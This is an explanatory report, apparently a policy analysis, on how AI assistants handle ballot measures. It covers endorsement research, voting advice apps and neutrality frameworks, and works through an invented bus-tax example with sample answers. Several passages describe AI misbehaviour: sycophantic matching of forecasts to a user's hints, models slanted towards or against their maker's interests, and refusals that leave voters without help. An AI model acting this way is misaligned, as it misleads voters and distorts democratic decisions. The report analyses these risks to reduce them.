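| Inform only | Explains the measure and both sides' arguments |
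| Match the user's values | Asks what the user cares about and works out which vote fits |
| Recommend when asked | Names a vote and guesses whatever the user hasn't said |
| State the model's own view | Says how it would vote and why |

Only refusing guarantees that an assistant never gives a voter a slanted or mistaken answer. That matters because, in a Forum AI test reported by Bloomberg, more than a third of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. But people who get a refusal still have to vote. In the New York Times account that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Yamil Velez, who worked on the experiment with covert persuasion, says that "it is important to think about what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours in the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search, but AI tools have since become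 more accurate. Refusal does the most harm to people who have no better source, such as someone voting on a local measure that no newspaper has covered. It is a poor general rule, but it makes sense when the assistant can't find the measure's text.

An assistant that only informs leaves the decision to the voter and can give everyone the same explanation. But someone can read all 14 summaries on a California ballot and still not know how to decide. In the San Diego exit poll, people who knew more about Proposition 7 were no better at voting in line with their preferences. The policy is also less neutral than it sounds, because the assistant's choice of facts can move opinion considerably.

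Matching a measure to a user's values helps them with the decision itself. Two users with opposite values should get opposite answers, so in principle the assistant doesn't push the whole electorate one way. But values seldom determine a vote without some assumption about what the measure will do, and the assistant can make that assumption without the user noticing.

The case for recommending a vote when asked is that it respects people who want advice. Few people would say that someone gives up their independence by asking an accountant or a well-informed friend what to do. Robert Siebelink, a Californian who faced 61 candidates for governor, filled out his ballot with Claude in less than half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, cut her research from about 20 hours to one. But a friend usually knows what the person cares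 about, while an assistant often has to guess, as the chatbots did with Lauren. Siebelink's confidence is also weak evidence that the advice was good, since the Oregon voters who felt best informed had read only a short official summary.

If a model leans towards one side anyway, stating its view could help users discount its explanation, much as Swiss voters can discount their government's. But a popular assistant could give the same recommendation in millions of private conversations, and a mistaken recommendation would push all those votes in the same direction. Some models probably also have no settled view to disclose. Mistral Large's votes on the Swiss measures, for example, depended heavily on the language.

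### The precedent of newspaper endorsements

Newspapers recommend votes on ballot measures as a matter of routine. Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *The Balanced U.S. Press*, collected nearly 23,000 endorsements that newspapers, parties and interest groups had made on US ballot propositions between 1996 and 2010. To place a newspaper politically, they looked at the cases in which it disagreed with most of its state's voters:

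Score = (disagreements from the right − disagreements from the left) ÷ all disagreements

A newspaper that disagreed with voters ten times, six from the right and four from the left, would score (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = +0.2, or slightly conservative. The average score was almost exactly zero, and newspapers were generally closer to the typical voter than interest groups were. Newspapers seemed more liberal than voters on social issues such as same-sex marriage and more conservative on economic issues such as the minimum wage.

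A widely read adviser can take sides without straying far from its audience's views. Newspapers also have limited influence. Puglisi and Snyder note that most well-designed studies find only small effects on votes, and that even a state's largest newspaper reaches a minority of households. Citrin and Perry write in *California Choices Offers Valuable Endorsement List* that newspaper endorsements are particularly persuasive when they reverse a past position. Readers can notice a reversal only if they know the newspaper's earlier position.

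An assistant's users have no such record to rely on. A newspaper prints one endorsement for everyone and its opponents can reply, whereas an assistant may tell two neighbours different things without either finding out. A state also has many newspapers, which often disagree, but a few companies supply most assistants. The comparison with newspapers would be fairer if a company published a single signed recommendation on each measure, with reasons. Even then, readers of a newspaper's opinion page know they are getting an opinion, while many people who ask an assistant about a measure want an explanation.

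### Who backs a measure

An assistant can also pass on other people's recommendations. In 1988, for example, Californians voted on five competing insurance initiatives. Proposition 104 was the insurance industry's plan, Proposition 100 had close links to trial lawyers, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests*. Only Proposition 103 passed, with 51.1% of the vote, while Proposition 104 got 25.3% (Los Angeles Times, *State Election Returns*).

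Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters in that election and found that a simple shortcut, knowing where the insurance industry stood, let badly informed people vote much like well-informed ones. On each of the five measures, voters who knew little about the contents but knew the industry's position were within 3 percentage points of the well informed, while voters who knew neither were 8 to 49 points away. This makes sense, because someone who thinks insurers charge too much can learn a lot about a plan from knowing that insurers wrote it.

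The finding suggests that a busy voter may get more from two sentences about a measure's backers than from a long summary. But Lupia's survey compared people who already knew the industry's position with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The knowledge score also gave credit for leaving wrong options unticked, so some people who were guessing could be counted as well informed.

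Lupia (1991) showed in *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* that without credible signals from others, rational voters can bring about the result they like least, which gives wealthy interests a chance to manipulate the outcome.

Burnett and McCubbins (2013), in *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom*, argue that other scholars forgot these limits and assumed that voters routinely make up for ignorance with endorsements. They tested this assumption on three measures from 2012: a North Carolina amendment against same-sex marriage, and California propositions on term limits and tobacco tax. Endorsements had a significant effect in only 7 of 15 tests, but in those they changed the probability of a "yes" or "no" vote by as much as 50%. Knowing the utilities' position had not helped voters on Proposition 7 either.

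Burnett and McCubbins explain that an endorsement is persuasive only if the voter believes that the endorser wants the same things and knows the subject. A penalty for lying, or a costly commitment such as heavy campaign spending, can partly substitute for shared interests. The endorsement also has to be easy to find and understand, and an assistant can help most with that.

Voters can misread endorsements too. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, asked 3,178 Americans to place 45 major interest groups politically. About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and people who did answer tended to assume a group shared their views. Liberals called conservative groups liberal or moderate more often than they called them conservative. In later experiments, people often approved more of their representative in Congress after learning that a group they actually disagreed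 with had rated the representative highly.

Voters who know more about politics can still be misled. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* examined what citizens knew about their senators' positions on seven votes in Congress. Politically interested people were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party, and the most likely to be wrong when the senator broke with it. Both studies concern politicians, but a voter could make the same mistakes about a measure. An assistant should therefore point out when a group has departed from its usual allies, and explain what an unfamiliar group does and who funds it. Voters would learn very little from the name of a committee called, say, "Neighbours for Affordable Power" if utilities had paid for it.

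### What matching can borrow from voting advice applications

Tens of millions of Europeans have used voting advice applications, so the idea of matching voters to parties by values is familiar. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Hartland and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, run by a federal agency, recorded 14.8 million uses before the 2024 European election. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on a series of statements, and can give some of them double weight. They then choose which parties to compare, and the software ranks those parties by how closely the user's answers match the ones the parties supplied themselves.

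Voters can't match their views to a ballot measure the way they can to a party's positions. A voter who wants affordable electricity can look up which party promises it, but someone has to work out what Proposition 7 would do to electricity bills.

AI tools have made mistakes even with political parties, an easier case than ballot measures. Before the 2025 German election, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* tested the chatbots Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE on five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the parties' own in 25% of cases and were the exact opposite in about 6%. WAHLWEISE's differed in 54%, although its website told users they could be sure of voting for the party that truly represented their interests. Some of the mismatches arose because the researchers counted refusals and missing information as "neutral".

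One of Wahl.Chat's errors was to infer from the liberal FDP's support for innovative, climate-friendly heating that the party would oppose letting new heaters run entirely on fossil fuels. The FDP actually supported allowing them. Matching a voter to a ballot measure requires the same kind of reasoning, from a general principle to a specific policy.

WAHLWEISE was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers removed the "neutral" option, its answer about a party's position changed from neutral or supportive to opposed in 99 of 190 cases. Today's models would probably do better on both tests, but they would have less information about most voters than about a party with a published programme.

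A conversation can still make people think through their reasons for a position in a way that a questionnaire can't. Shortly before the 2024 European election, Zhu and colleagues had 331 Germans talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4o. It answered open questions, then discussed up to ten policy statements and ranked the parties. People without a degree had about twice the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge as people with a master's degree or higher, though nobody tested what they had learned. Only 39% responded to all ten statements, so any benefit to most users seems to have come from the discussion rather than from a final ranking. One user said, "you had to think: okay, why am I actually for or against it?"

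Some participants worried that the chatbot echoed their opinions, while others praised it for giving counterarguments. Users further to the right were more likely to find it biased. The participants leaned left and 88% had already used Wahl-O-Mat, so the results may not apply to people who avoid politics.

### When the same values support "yes" and "no"

An assistant can sometimes match a user's preference to a vote without predicting the measure's effects. A Californian who wants the high-income tax rates to continue should vote "yes" on Proposition 3, because its text keeps them. Someone who usually follows a particular union can ask what it recommends. In both cases the user has decided what to want or whom to trust, and the assistant only has to report a fact. Refusing to name the vote would be unhelpful, particularly when voters can easily mix up "yes" and "no".

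Proposition 7 was harder. Burnett and colleagues report that the Legislative Analyst thought higher electricity rates were more likely in the short term and called the long-term effect unknown. Consider a hypothetical voter who wants more renewable power and would pay up to $10 a month extra for it. If one forecast puts the increase at $4 a month and another at $20, the first supports a "yes" vote and the second a "no" vote, even though the voter's values haven't changed.

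An assistant could try to combine the forecasts. If it gives the higher one a probability of *p*, the expected increase in dollars is:

4 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 4 + 16*p*

This stays below $10 as long as *p* is less than 0.375. An assistant would say "yes" if it put the chance that the higher forecast is right at 30%, and "no" if it put it at 45%. The average isn't always the right test, because a voter on a tight budget might reject even a small risk of paying $20.

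If the assistant replied only that "yes" fits the voter's values, it would hide the dispute over how much bills will rise. It would be better to say that "yes" fits if the voter expects bills to rise by less than $10 and "no" fits if they expect more, and then explain who predicts what and why. Many users will find that less satisfying, but it shows them which judgement is disputed, and an assistant should not invent a probability when the official analyst has called the effect unknown.

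The assistant can be sycophantic at several points. It might give the $4 forecast to a user who mentions having solar panels and the $20 one to a user who complains about taxes, though neither remark bears on which forecast is right. It might also exaggerate a value by treating "I care about the climate" as if it outweighed any increase in bills. And if the user asks "So I should vote yes?", the easiest reply is to agree. All of these would look like faithful matching, so they are harder to notice than ordinary flattery.

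Before a local school board election, the persuasion researcher David Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum to an AI and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who followed local politics more closely approved of his reasoning, though they may well share his outlook. In the same New York Times account, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Rand warned that AI tends to mirror users' biases.

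An assistant that avoids sycophancy can still sway many voters in the same direction. If it relied on the $20 forecast for everyone, it would push every voter who cared about both clean power and bills towards "no". Matching spreads an assistant's influence across both sides only when voters' values decide the answer, and could have much the same effect as an endorsement when a forecast decides it.

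### Discussion without a recommendation

CivicChats, a research chatbot for ballot measures from the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, lets the user decide how to vote. Its creators' introduction, *CivicChats*, describes three modes. The question mode explains a measure and the main considerations without favouring a side. The argumentative mode gives strong arguments against the user's position. The reflective mode asks what values lie behind the user's reaction, what their position depends on and what would change their mind. Users can record a position of "yes", "no" or "undecided" and update it.

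The reflective mode seems well suited to a measure like Proposition 7, because asking what a position depends on should reveal the disputed forecast. The user also does the matching, so the assistant has less room to slip in an assumption, though its questions could still be leading.

Users choose the argumentative mode and are told what it does, but it could still shift a result. A tool that always argues against the user pulls opinion towards an even split, even if it argues equally well for both sides. Suppose 60 of 100 users start at "yes" and 40 at "no", and the opposing arguments persuade a tenth of each group to switch. Six people move to "no" and four move to "yes", so support falls from 60 to 58.

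The team also built CivicEval, in which a separate model checks conversations for even-handedness and sycophancy. This tests the chatbot's behaviour, but it is still unknown whether voters benefit. According to the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, a preregistered study is comparing the three modes with non-chatbot alternatives. The study will assess how well people understand a ballot measure and its trade-offs, how confident they are and how well they justify their positions, with a follow-up after a month.

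Mourad Heddaya, a member of the team, objects to endorsements because they "replace deliberation rather than facilitate it". Lupia's results suggest that endorsements can still help someone who wasn't going to deliberate anyway. Few people will have a reflective conversation about each of 14 propositions. If a voter with ten minutes left says "just tell me", an assistant can list who supports and opposes each measure, explain what those groups want, and offer a longer discussion of the one or two measures the voter cares about most.

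## What if the measure would regulate AI companies?

When a measure would regulate AI companies, an assistant should say what the company that made it stands to gain or lose, and then explain the measure as it would any other. In 2026, OpenAI sponsored a proposed California initiative on chatbots and children. No AI initiative reached the state's ballot, but voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, which house the computers AI companies need to train and run their models.

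### California's five AI initiatives

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of AI. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had written the bill, put similar rules into an initiative. By December Californians had proposed five initiatives on AI, according to Wolffe's *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*.

| Who filed it | What it would have done | Outcome |
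|---|---|---|
| James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media | Banned the riskiest AI products for children, including some companion chatbots; added penalties in lawsuits over harm to children; banned pupils' smartphones at school | Failed, 7 July 2026 |
| Thomas Hiltachk, for OpenAI | At first, largely repeated an existing state law; later became a joint measure with Common Sense Media | Failed, 21 August 2026 |
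| Poornima Ramarao, mother of an OpenAI whistleblower | Created a state board to oversee research nonprofits that turn into businesses | Failed, 14 August 2026 |
| Alexander Oldham, a Point Richmond resident (two initiatives) | Held AI companies to certain standards and given workers a share of the benefits | Withdrawn, 26 February 2026 |

Hiltachk filed OpenAI's initiative on 5 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. The initiative would have required chatbots to tell minors that they were talking to an AI, and companies to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. Newsom had already signed a similar law. That law's sponsor, state senator Steve Padilla, accused OpenAI of trying to make the law "exceptionally difficult to modify or strengthen".

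On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced that they would support a single measure that would have required AI companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, limit harmful or manipulative content for minors and pay for yearly independent safety audits. CalMatters (2026) reported that the combined text left out the smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also replaced the right to sue with enforcement by the Attorney General, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

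Common Sense Media's announcement called the OpenAI-backed proposal "the strongest measure of its kind in the United States". Other online safety groups said it would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

The joint measure failed because its sponsors did not file enough signatures, as the state elections analyst Hackeling (2026) recorded in *Initiative*, a memo to county officials. Steyer's original failed for the same reason, according to an earlier memo by Hackeling (2026). Both are on the California Secretary of State's (2026) list of failed petitions, along with Ramarao's. Oldham withdrew his two, according to Ballotpedia's pages *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)* and *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)*.

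The legislature instead passed a law, which Newsom signed on 10 September. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

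An assistant could easily have got the joint measure wrong. CalMatters reported that it needed 874,641 signatures, the number for a constitutional amendment. But the measure was an ordinary statute and needed 546,651, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative has Entered Circulation* (2026). During the signature drive, Ballotpedia's page still described OpenAI's original terms above the official summary of the joint measure. The petition stayed formally open until August, but measures had to qualify by 25 June for the November ballot. An assistant asked in July whether Californians would vote on it that autumn should therefore have said no.

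### Votes on data centres

Local measures on data centres did reach voters. In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require public approval for large tax districts, which cities use to finance development, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

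Many of the results were lopsided. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted on charter amendments supported by Conserve Ohio, a group that wants to restrict very large data centres. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

It is hard to say how much AI companies spent on these measures. *Revealed* (Donnelly and Takver, 2026) reports that a group called Build American AI bought at least $2.54 million of television adverts in Ohio and confirmed spending more than $5 million across Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that the group said in September it had $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres. But the Ohio adverts praised data centres in general, so we can't assign that money to any one of the 41 measures.

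Not all of it came from AI companies, either. Build American AI is an affiliate of Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The fund had raised about $126 million by late October, mostly for candidate races. A voter who asked ChatGPT who was behind the adverts would probably want to know about Brockman's donation, even though it doesn't make OpenAI a donor.

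### Why the maker's stake matters

An AI company that opposes a measure may pay for adverts and also write the explanation voters read to check them. An electricity company can pay for adverts too, but it doesn't usually write that explanation. One Build American AI advert credited data centres with more than 95,000 jobs in Ohio. If a voter asked ChatGPT whether that was true, the answer would have been shaped by a company whose president had helped fund Build American AI's parent organisation.

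Like OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have such a stake. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre in Piqua, Ohio, where voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (a vote on officials, not a ballot measure). In Texas, the planned 6,400-megawatt Nexus Hubbard site would mostly serve Anthropic, and the incoming governor campaigned on a moratorium on data centres. A Texan who asked Claude about a local measure on data centres would be asking an assistant made by a company that needs them.

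An AI company may want a measure that regulates it to pass. OpenAI wanted the joint measure to pass, but it had an obvious reason to oppose Ramarao's, which would have required some AI developers to get a state board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. A large company may even welcome a costly rule if smaller rivals would struggle more to comply.

A company could deliberately slant an assistant by writing instructions or choosing training examples that favour its side. OpenAI has promised not to use ChatGPT's standing instructions this way, but outsiders would need access to the company's training data and internal documents to rule out deliberate slant.

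A model can also absorb a slant that nobody intended. Its training data may include many announcements and interviews in which AI companies argue that a rule is unworkable. Further training on a company's own principles might also teach it the company's view of regulation. A model trained on news from 2026 could equally be slanted against the industry, because that news includes many reports of communities fighting data centres.

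Even a fair answer can look biased when it suits the company that makes the assistant. In the spring of 2026, ChatGPT could truthfully have said that the joint measure would require independent safety audits. A critic of OpenAI might have taken that for advertising, and one answer would not have been enough to show whether the critic was right. Voters who distrust the assistant may dismiss accurate information.

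### What the opinion shifts on AI policy show

In the DeliberationBench experiment, participants' ratings on questions about how chatbots should behave moved by an average of 1.30 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.94 on the other policy questions. This difference doesn't by itself show that the models pushed harder where their makers had something at stake.

The figures don't show this, because they measure the size of each person's change, not its direction. If one person moves from 3 to 5 and another from 7 to 5, the average change is 2 points, but average opinion stays at 5.

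People's views on AI were probably also less settled, and so easier to change. Few will have considered one of the study's questions, whether a chatbot designed to tell jokes should be free to offend. Some of the extra change may also be noise, because participants were no more likely to say that the conversation had changed their views on AI than on the other topics.

Hewitt and colleagues found similar effects across the six models, which suggests that each model wasn't simply promoting its own maker. But the models might share a slant, since all six makers sell AI and could benefit from the same policies. The deliberative poll could have the same slant, because the AI questions came from the 2023 Meta Community Forum, and Meta makes Llama, one of the models tested.

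A better test would use questions where one answer clearly benefits companies. One proposal in the experiment was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". If conversations with a chatbot raised support for this proposal while deliberation lowered it, researchers would have reason to suspect a slant.

### Four ways to handle the conflict

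**Disclosing the stake.** Newspapers often disclose when a story concerns their owner, and an assistant could do the same. In spring 2026 ChatGPT might have begun an answer about the joint measure with "OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is sponsoring this measure." The disclosure takes one sentence, and voters would want to know who is sponsoring any measure. But they still couldn't tell how far to discount the rest of the answer, and people in the basic income experiment changed their views even when they could see that the chatbot was biased.

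The disclosure also has to be up to date. OpenAI filed a rival to Common Sense Media's initiative, then co-sponsored a joint one about five weeks later, so a model relying on its training could have misstated OpenAI's position. Companies could avoid this by keeping a public list of the measures they fund, support or oppose, and having the assistant check it. The list should include large donations by senior executives, labelled as personal.

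**Answering only from official texts** limits how much of its own material a model can add, but the model still chooses what to quote. It would have hidden OpenAI's role in the California measure. The state's official notice names Hiltachk as the proponent, gives an office address in Sacramento and doesn't mention OpenAI. The official summary lists enforcement by the Attorney General but doesn't explain that an earlier proposal had included a right to sue.

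Official wording can also leave out the subject of a local dispute. The title of the Port Washington measure mentioned tax districts worth more than $10 million but not data centres, so a voter who read only the title might not have realised that the dispute was about data centres.

An assistant could give a short explanation and link to independent sources. This is sensible, but the company still chooses the links, and a source that looks independent may have joined one of the campaigns. Many parents might naturally have turned to Common Sense Media to check a measure on children and AI, but from January 2026 it was OpenAI's co-sponsor. Outside sources also make mistakes, as CalMatters did with the number of signatures. Where a town has no local newspaper, the only detailed pages may come from the developer and its opponents.

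A company could test its own model and its competitors' on the same measure and publish the answers. If ChatGPT alone had left out the criticism of the joint measure, OpenAI would have had a specific fault to explain and correct. The comparison wouldn't show whether the fault was deliberate, but fixing it would help voters either way.

Comparing a company's model with its rivals' models works less well when the rivals have the same interest. Suppose support for a ban on data centres falls by 6 points among people who discuss it with one company's model, and by an average of 5 among people who use its rivals' models. The difference is only 1 point, and the comparison can't show whether the other 5 come from good arguments or from a slant that the whole industry shares. Researchers would also need a comparison group that reads a briefing approved by both campaigns.

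Disclosure should come first, because voters can use it immediately and it doesn't stop the assistant from answering. The assistant should also explain what the measure does, using the official text, and who is behind it, using campaign records and news reports. Of the four remedies, only published comparisons could show whether that explanation was fair. Sending users elsewhere without an answer makes sense mainly when such comparisons have shown a company's assistant to be unfair and the company hasn't yet fixed the problem.

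### Leaning against the maker

A company that fears accusations of bias may overcorrect. ChatGPT could have opened every answer about the joint measure with critics' objections, or described OpenAI's motives more harshly than those of any other sponsor. Even if the assistant had appeared independent, voters would have got a slanted answer about a measure that might have protected children.

This slant could be unusually persuasive. People have good reason to trust someone who argues against their own interest, and newspaper endorsements seem to carry more weight when they reverse a past position. A voter who thought "even OpenAI's own chatbot is against it" might not research the measure any further. That trust would also give a company a reason to let its assistant criticise it on minor measures, since a reputation for candour could help the company on a more important one.

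An assistant can disclose its maker's interest in one sentence and then treat each side as it would on a measure about rent or parking. A developer could check this by asking ChatGPT about an invented measure twice, once with OpenAI as the sponsor and once with Google. Apart from the disclosure, the two explanations should match. If the explanation is more favourable when OpenAI is the sponsor, the model is biased towards its maker, and if it is less favourable, the model is overcorrecting.

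## What would a full specification say?

A full specification would cover what an assistant should include when it explains a ballot measure, how it should treat each side's claims and when it should leave the decision to the voter. It could also define which meaning of neutrality applies to each kind of question, but it couldn't make the assistant perfectly neutral, because the usual meanings conflict. Some of its rules would be based on evidence or official precedent, and others would be value judgements that a reasonable person could reject.

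### An invented bus tax

Suppose a city is about to vote on Measure T, which would charge property owners $120 a year per parcel for ten years to fund buses. A parcel is a piece of property with its own tax record, so a cottage and a department store would each pay $120. The city has 80,000 parcels, but 4,000 belong to low-income pensioners and would be exempt, so the city controller, who oversees its accounts, expects the tax to raise about $9.1 million a year (76,000 × $120).

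The bus agency expects to be $9 million a year short and plans to cut 6 of its 30 routes if the measure fails. The new money could be spent only on running buses, but nothing in the measure would stop the city council from reducing the $20 million a year it already gives the agency. The bus drivers' union is paying for the "yes" campaign and a landlords' association for the "no" campaign.

Measure T is similar to but simpler than San Francisco's Proposition H, a parcel tax for the city's Muni transit system that voters approved in November 2026 (Hughes, *Proposition H*, 2026).

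### Can an assistant be neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can avoid favouring some political views over others. A moderate view is still a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from data that people have slanted, often unintentionally. Because a model's answers vary by chance, a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular conversation.

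The point about moderate views matters less for ballot measures. An assistant explaining Measure T only has to describe the choice, not support a compromise tax of $60. However, what it includes can still favour a side.

*Neutral* can also describe an assistant's aim or its effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished these two from neutrality of procedure and thought that nobody could achieve all three together. Rawls called neutrality of effect "undoubtedly impossible". It also isn't desirable for an assistant, since some people will change their vote when they learn that the council could cut its own contribution.

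Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | Applied to Measure T | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss it | The voter learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Describe the bus network instead | The question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | Set out every reasonable view | Answers get long, and weak claims can look as good as strong ones |
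| Output transparency | Label a slanted answer as slanted | The label doesn't remove the influence |
| Uniform neutrality | Give everyone the same answer | It ignores what the individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's politics | It reinforces the user's existing views |
| System transparency | Publish the model's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Let voters choose among assistants with different slants | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

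Uniform neutrality suits explanations, and reasonable pluralism suits arguments. Models can already provide reasonable pluralism. In a test by Fisher and colleagues, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of questions about political opinions, although DeepSeek's R1 took a side on about a fifth of them. Deciding how much weight to give each view is harder.

### Equal space, equal quality or weight by evidence

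Suppose supporters of Measure T have one main argument, that six bus routes would otherwise close. Opponents have three: a flat tax is hard on people with small homes, the council could take its own money back, and the agency should cut costs first. If an assistant gave both sides equal space, the standard in Australia's official guide, it would have to pad the "yes" case or trim the "no" case. To give them equal quality of engagement, it would take the same care over both, and the "no" case might run longer.

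Weighting by evidence can conflict with both. If opponents also claimed that the tax would rise every year, an assistant should tell voters that this is false, because the measure fixes it at $120. A rule of equal space would give the false claim as much room as the truth. But evidence can't show whether a cottage and a department store should pay the same tax.

An assistant should weigh factual claims by the evidence and engage equally well with each side's arguments about values. It still needs a good reason to write much more about one side, because the number of facts given for each side can affect how much an answer sways people.

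*False balance* means presenting two claims as equally supported when the evidence clearly favours one. "Supporters say the tax is fixed, but opponents say it will rise" is an example, even though it reports both campaigns correctly. The opposite mistake is presenting a value judgement as a fact, for instance by calling the flat tax unfair. One test for a value judgement is whether people who agreed on every fact could still disagree about it, as they could about the tax's fairness but not its rate.

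*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking people on both sides whether they approve of an answer. The method rules out any answer if another would get more approval from one side without getting less from the other. It treats the remaining answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval as the most neutral.

In one study, 7,434 Americans rated their approval of AI answers on 20 divisive issues from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. When the researchers had it write a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. People gave about 0.75 to answers that argued for their own side, so balance reduced approval only slightly on average. The drop was larger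 on some issues, particularly abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%.

Approval is a good test of how an answer treats arguments, but it may be a poor test of its facts, because people can approve of an error. Stray and colleagues expect that requiring approval from both sides would encourage accuracy, but they tested only issues that depend on values. Complaints about false balance can be mistaken too. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers (public money for private schooling) because "there are not two sides of this coin". Whether to have vouchers is partly a question of values, so the participant was disagreeing with one side rather than finding a fault in the answer.

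### What does the measure do?

OpenAI illustrates its rules with pairs of good and bad answers and wants readers to be able to recognise an answer as "clearly inside or outside the lines". Four such pairs for Measure T show what the rules would change.

**Explain the current law, the proposed change, and what "yes" and "no" would each do, using the official text.** *Basis: official precedent.*

San Francisco's Ballot Simplification Committee writes a neutral digest of each local measure. Its digest of Proposition H, *Parcel Tax to Fund Muni Operations* (2026), opens with a passage headed "The Way It Is Now". A draft by the committee ended with the meaning of a "yes" and a "no" vote. It also explained that landlords could pass on up to half of the tax to tenants in some rent-controlled homes, with a limit of $65 per home. A renter would want to know that and might not think to ask.

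In California, the ballot statement for a local tax must give the tax's rate, its duration and the amount it would raise each year, according to Justia's *2025 California Code* (2025). The statement must also be impartial, a requirement that a commentary in CalMatters (2023) describes as an attempt to stop sponsors from using the 75-word statement to campaign.

Here is a poor answer to "What does Measure T do?"

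> Measure T would protect our bus service for a small annual fee. If you'd rather keep things as they are, vote no.

A good answer would be:

> Property owners don't pay a parcel tax for buses now. Measure T would charge them $120 a year for each property, whatever its size, for ten years. The money could go only to running buses, and low-income pensioners would be exempt. If "yes" wins, the tax starts next July. If "no" wins, there is no new tax, and the bus agency plans to cut 6 of its 30 routes.

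The poor answer breaks the rule by leaving out the amount and duration. It is also wrong about the effect of a "no" vote, since the bus network would probably shrink.

**Include the facts that an informed supporter or opponent would most object to leaving out.** *Basis: value judgement.*

Even a neutral summary must select among relevant facts, and people can disagree about which to include. San Francisco's transit agency, SFMTA, which stood to receive the money from Proposition H, asked the committee to add language about audits and oversight. Its *Request for Reconsideration* argued that the public should know Muni would be "good stewards of their tax dollars". An opponent might have preferred to mention another relevant fact, that the city could reduce its existing support for Muni. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, makes this point in its guide, *San Francisco Proposition H*.

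The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) explains that accuracy doesn't settle such choices, because democratic theorists also care about who controls which evidence people see and how it is framed. For Measure T, an assistant should mention the planned route cuts and the council's freedom to reduce its contribution. If another measure on the same ballot could cancel the tax, the assistant should mention that too.

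### What would happen if it passed?

**Give the source and date of each figure, and say how uncertain it is.** *Basis: official precedent.*

The Swiss court's ruling on the marriage-penalty vote is the clearest precedent. Proposition H shows how easily a measure can end up with several revenue estimates even when nobody is hiding anything. In December 2025 the mayor's team expected its proposal to raise about $187 million a year, according to GrowSF's *Muni Parcel Tax Details* (2025). By June supporters' estimate was about $160 million, according to SFist's *Measure to Fund Muni Through Annual Parcel Tax* (2026). GrowSF later attributed a figure of about $177 million to the city controller. These estimates may have covered different versions of the tax or different years, so none is necessarily wrong. A voter who sees only the $187 million figure can't tell that it is the oldest of the three.

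**Separate settled facts from disputed forecasts, and explain what the dispute depends on.** *Basis: official precedent.*

The City of San Francisco publishes a measure's legal text, the controller's statement and the campaigns' arguments as separate documents. An assistant has to make the same separation within a few sentences. Asked "Will Measure T save the bus routes?", it might give this poor answer:

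> Yes. It will raise $9.1 million a year, which covers the $9 million shortfall.

A good answer would be:

> It might. In August the city controller estimated that the tax would raise about $9.1 million a year, and the bus agency expects to be $9 million short. But the council could cut the $20 million it gives the buses now. Supporters expect the council to keep paying, while opponents expect it to spend some of that money elsewhere. If the council cut $4 million, the agency would still be about $3.9 million short.

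Both answers use the same correct figures. The poor one breaks the rule on disputed forecasts by assuming the council won't change its contribution.

**Tell the user when sources are missing, vague or contradictory.** *Basis: evidence.*

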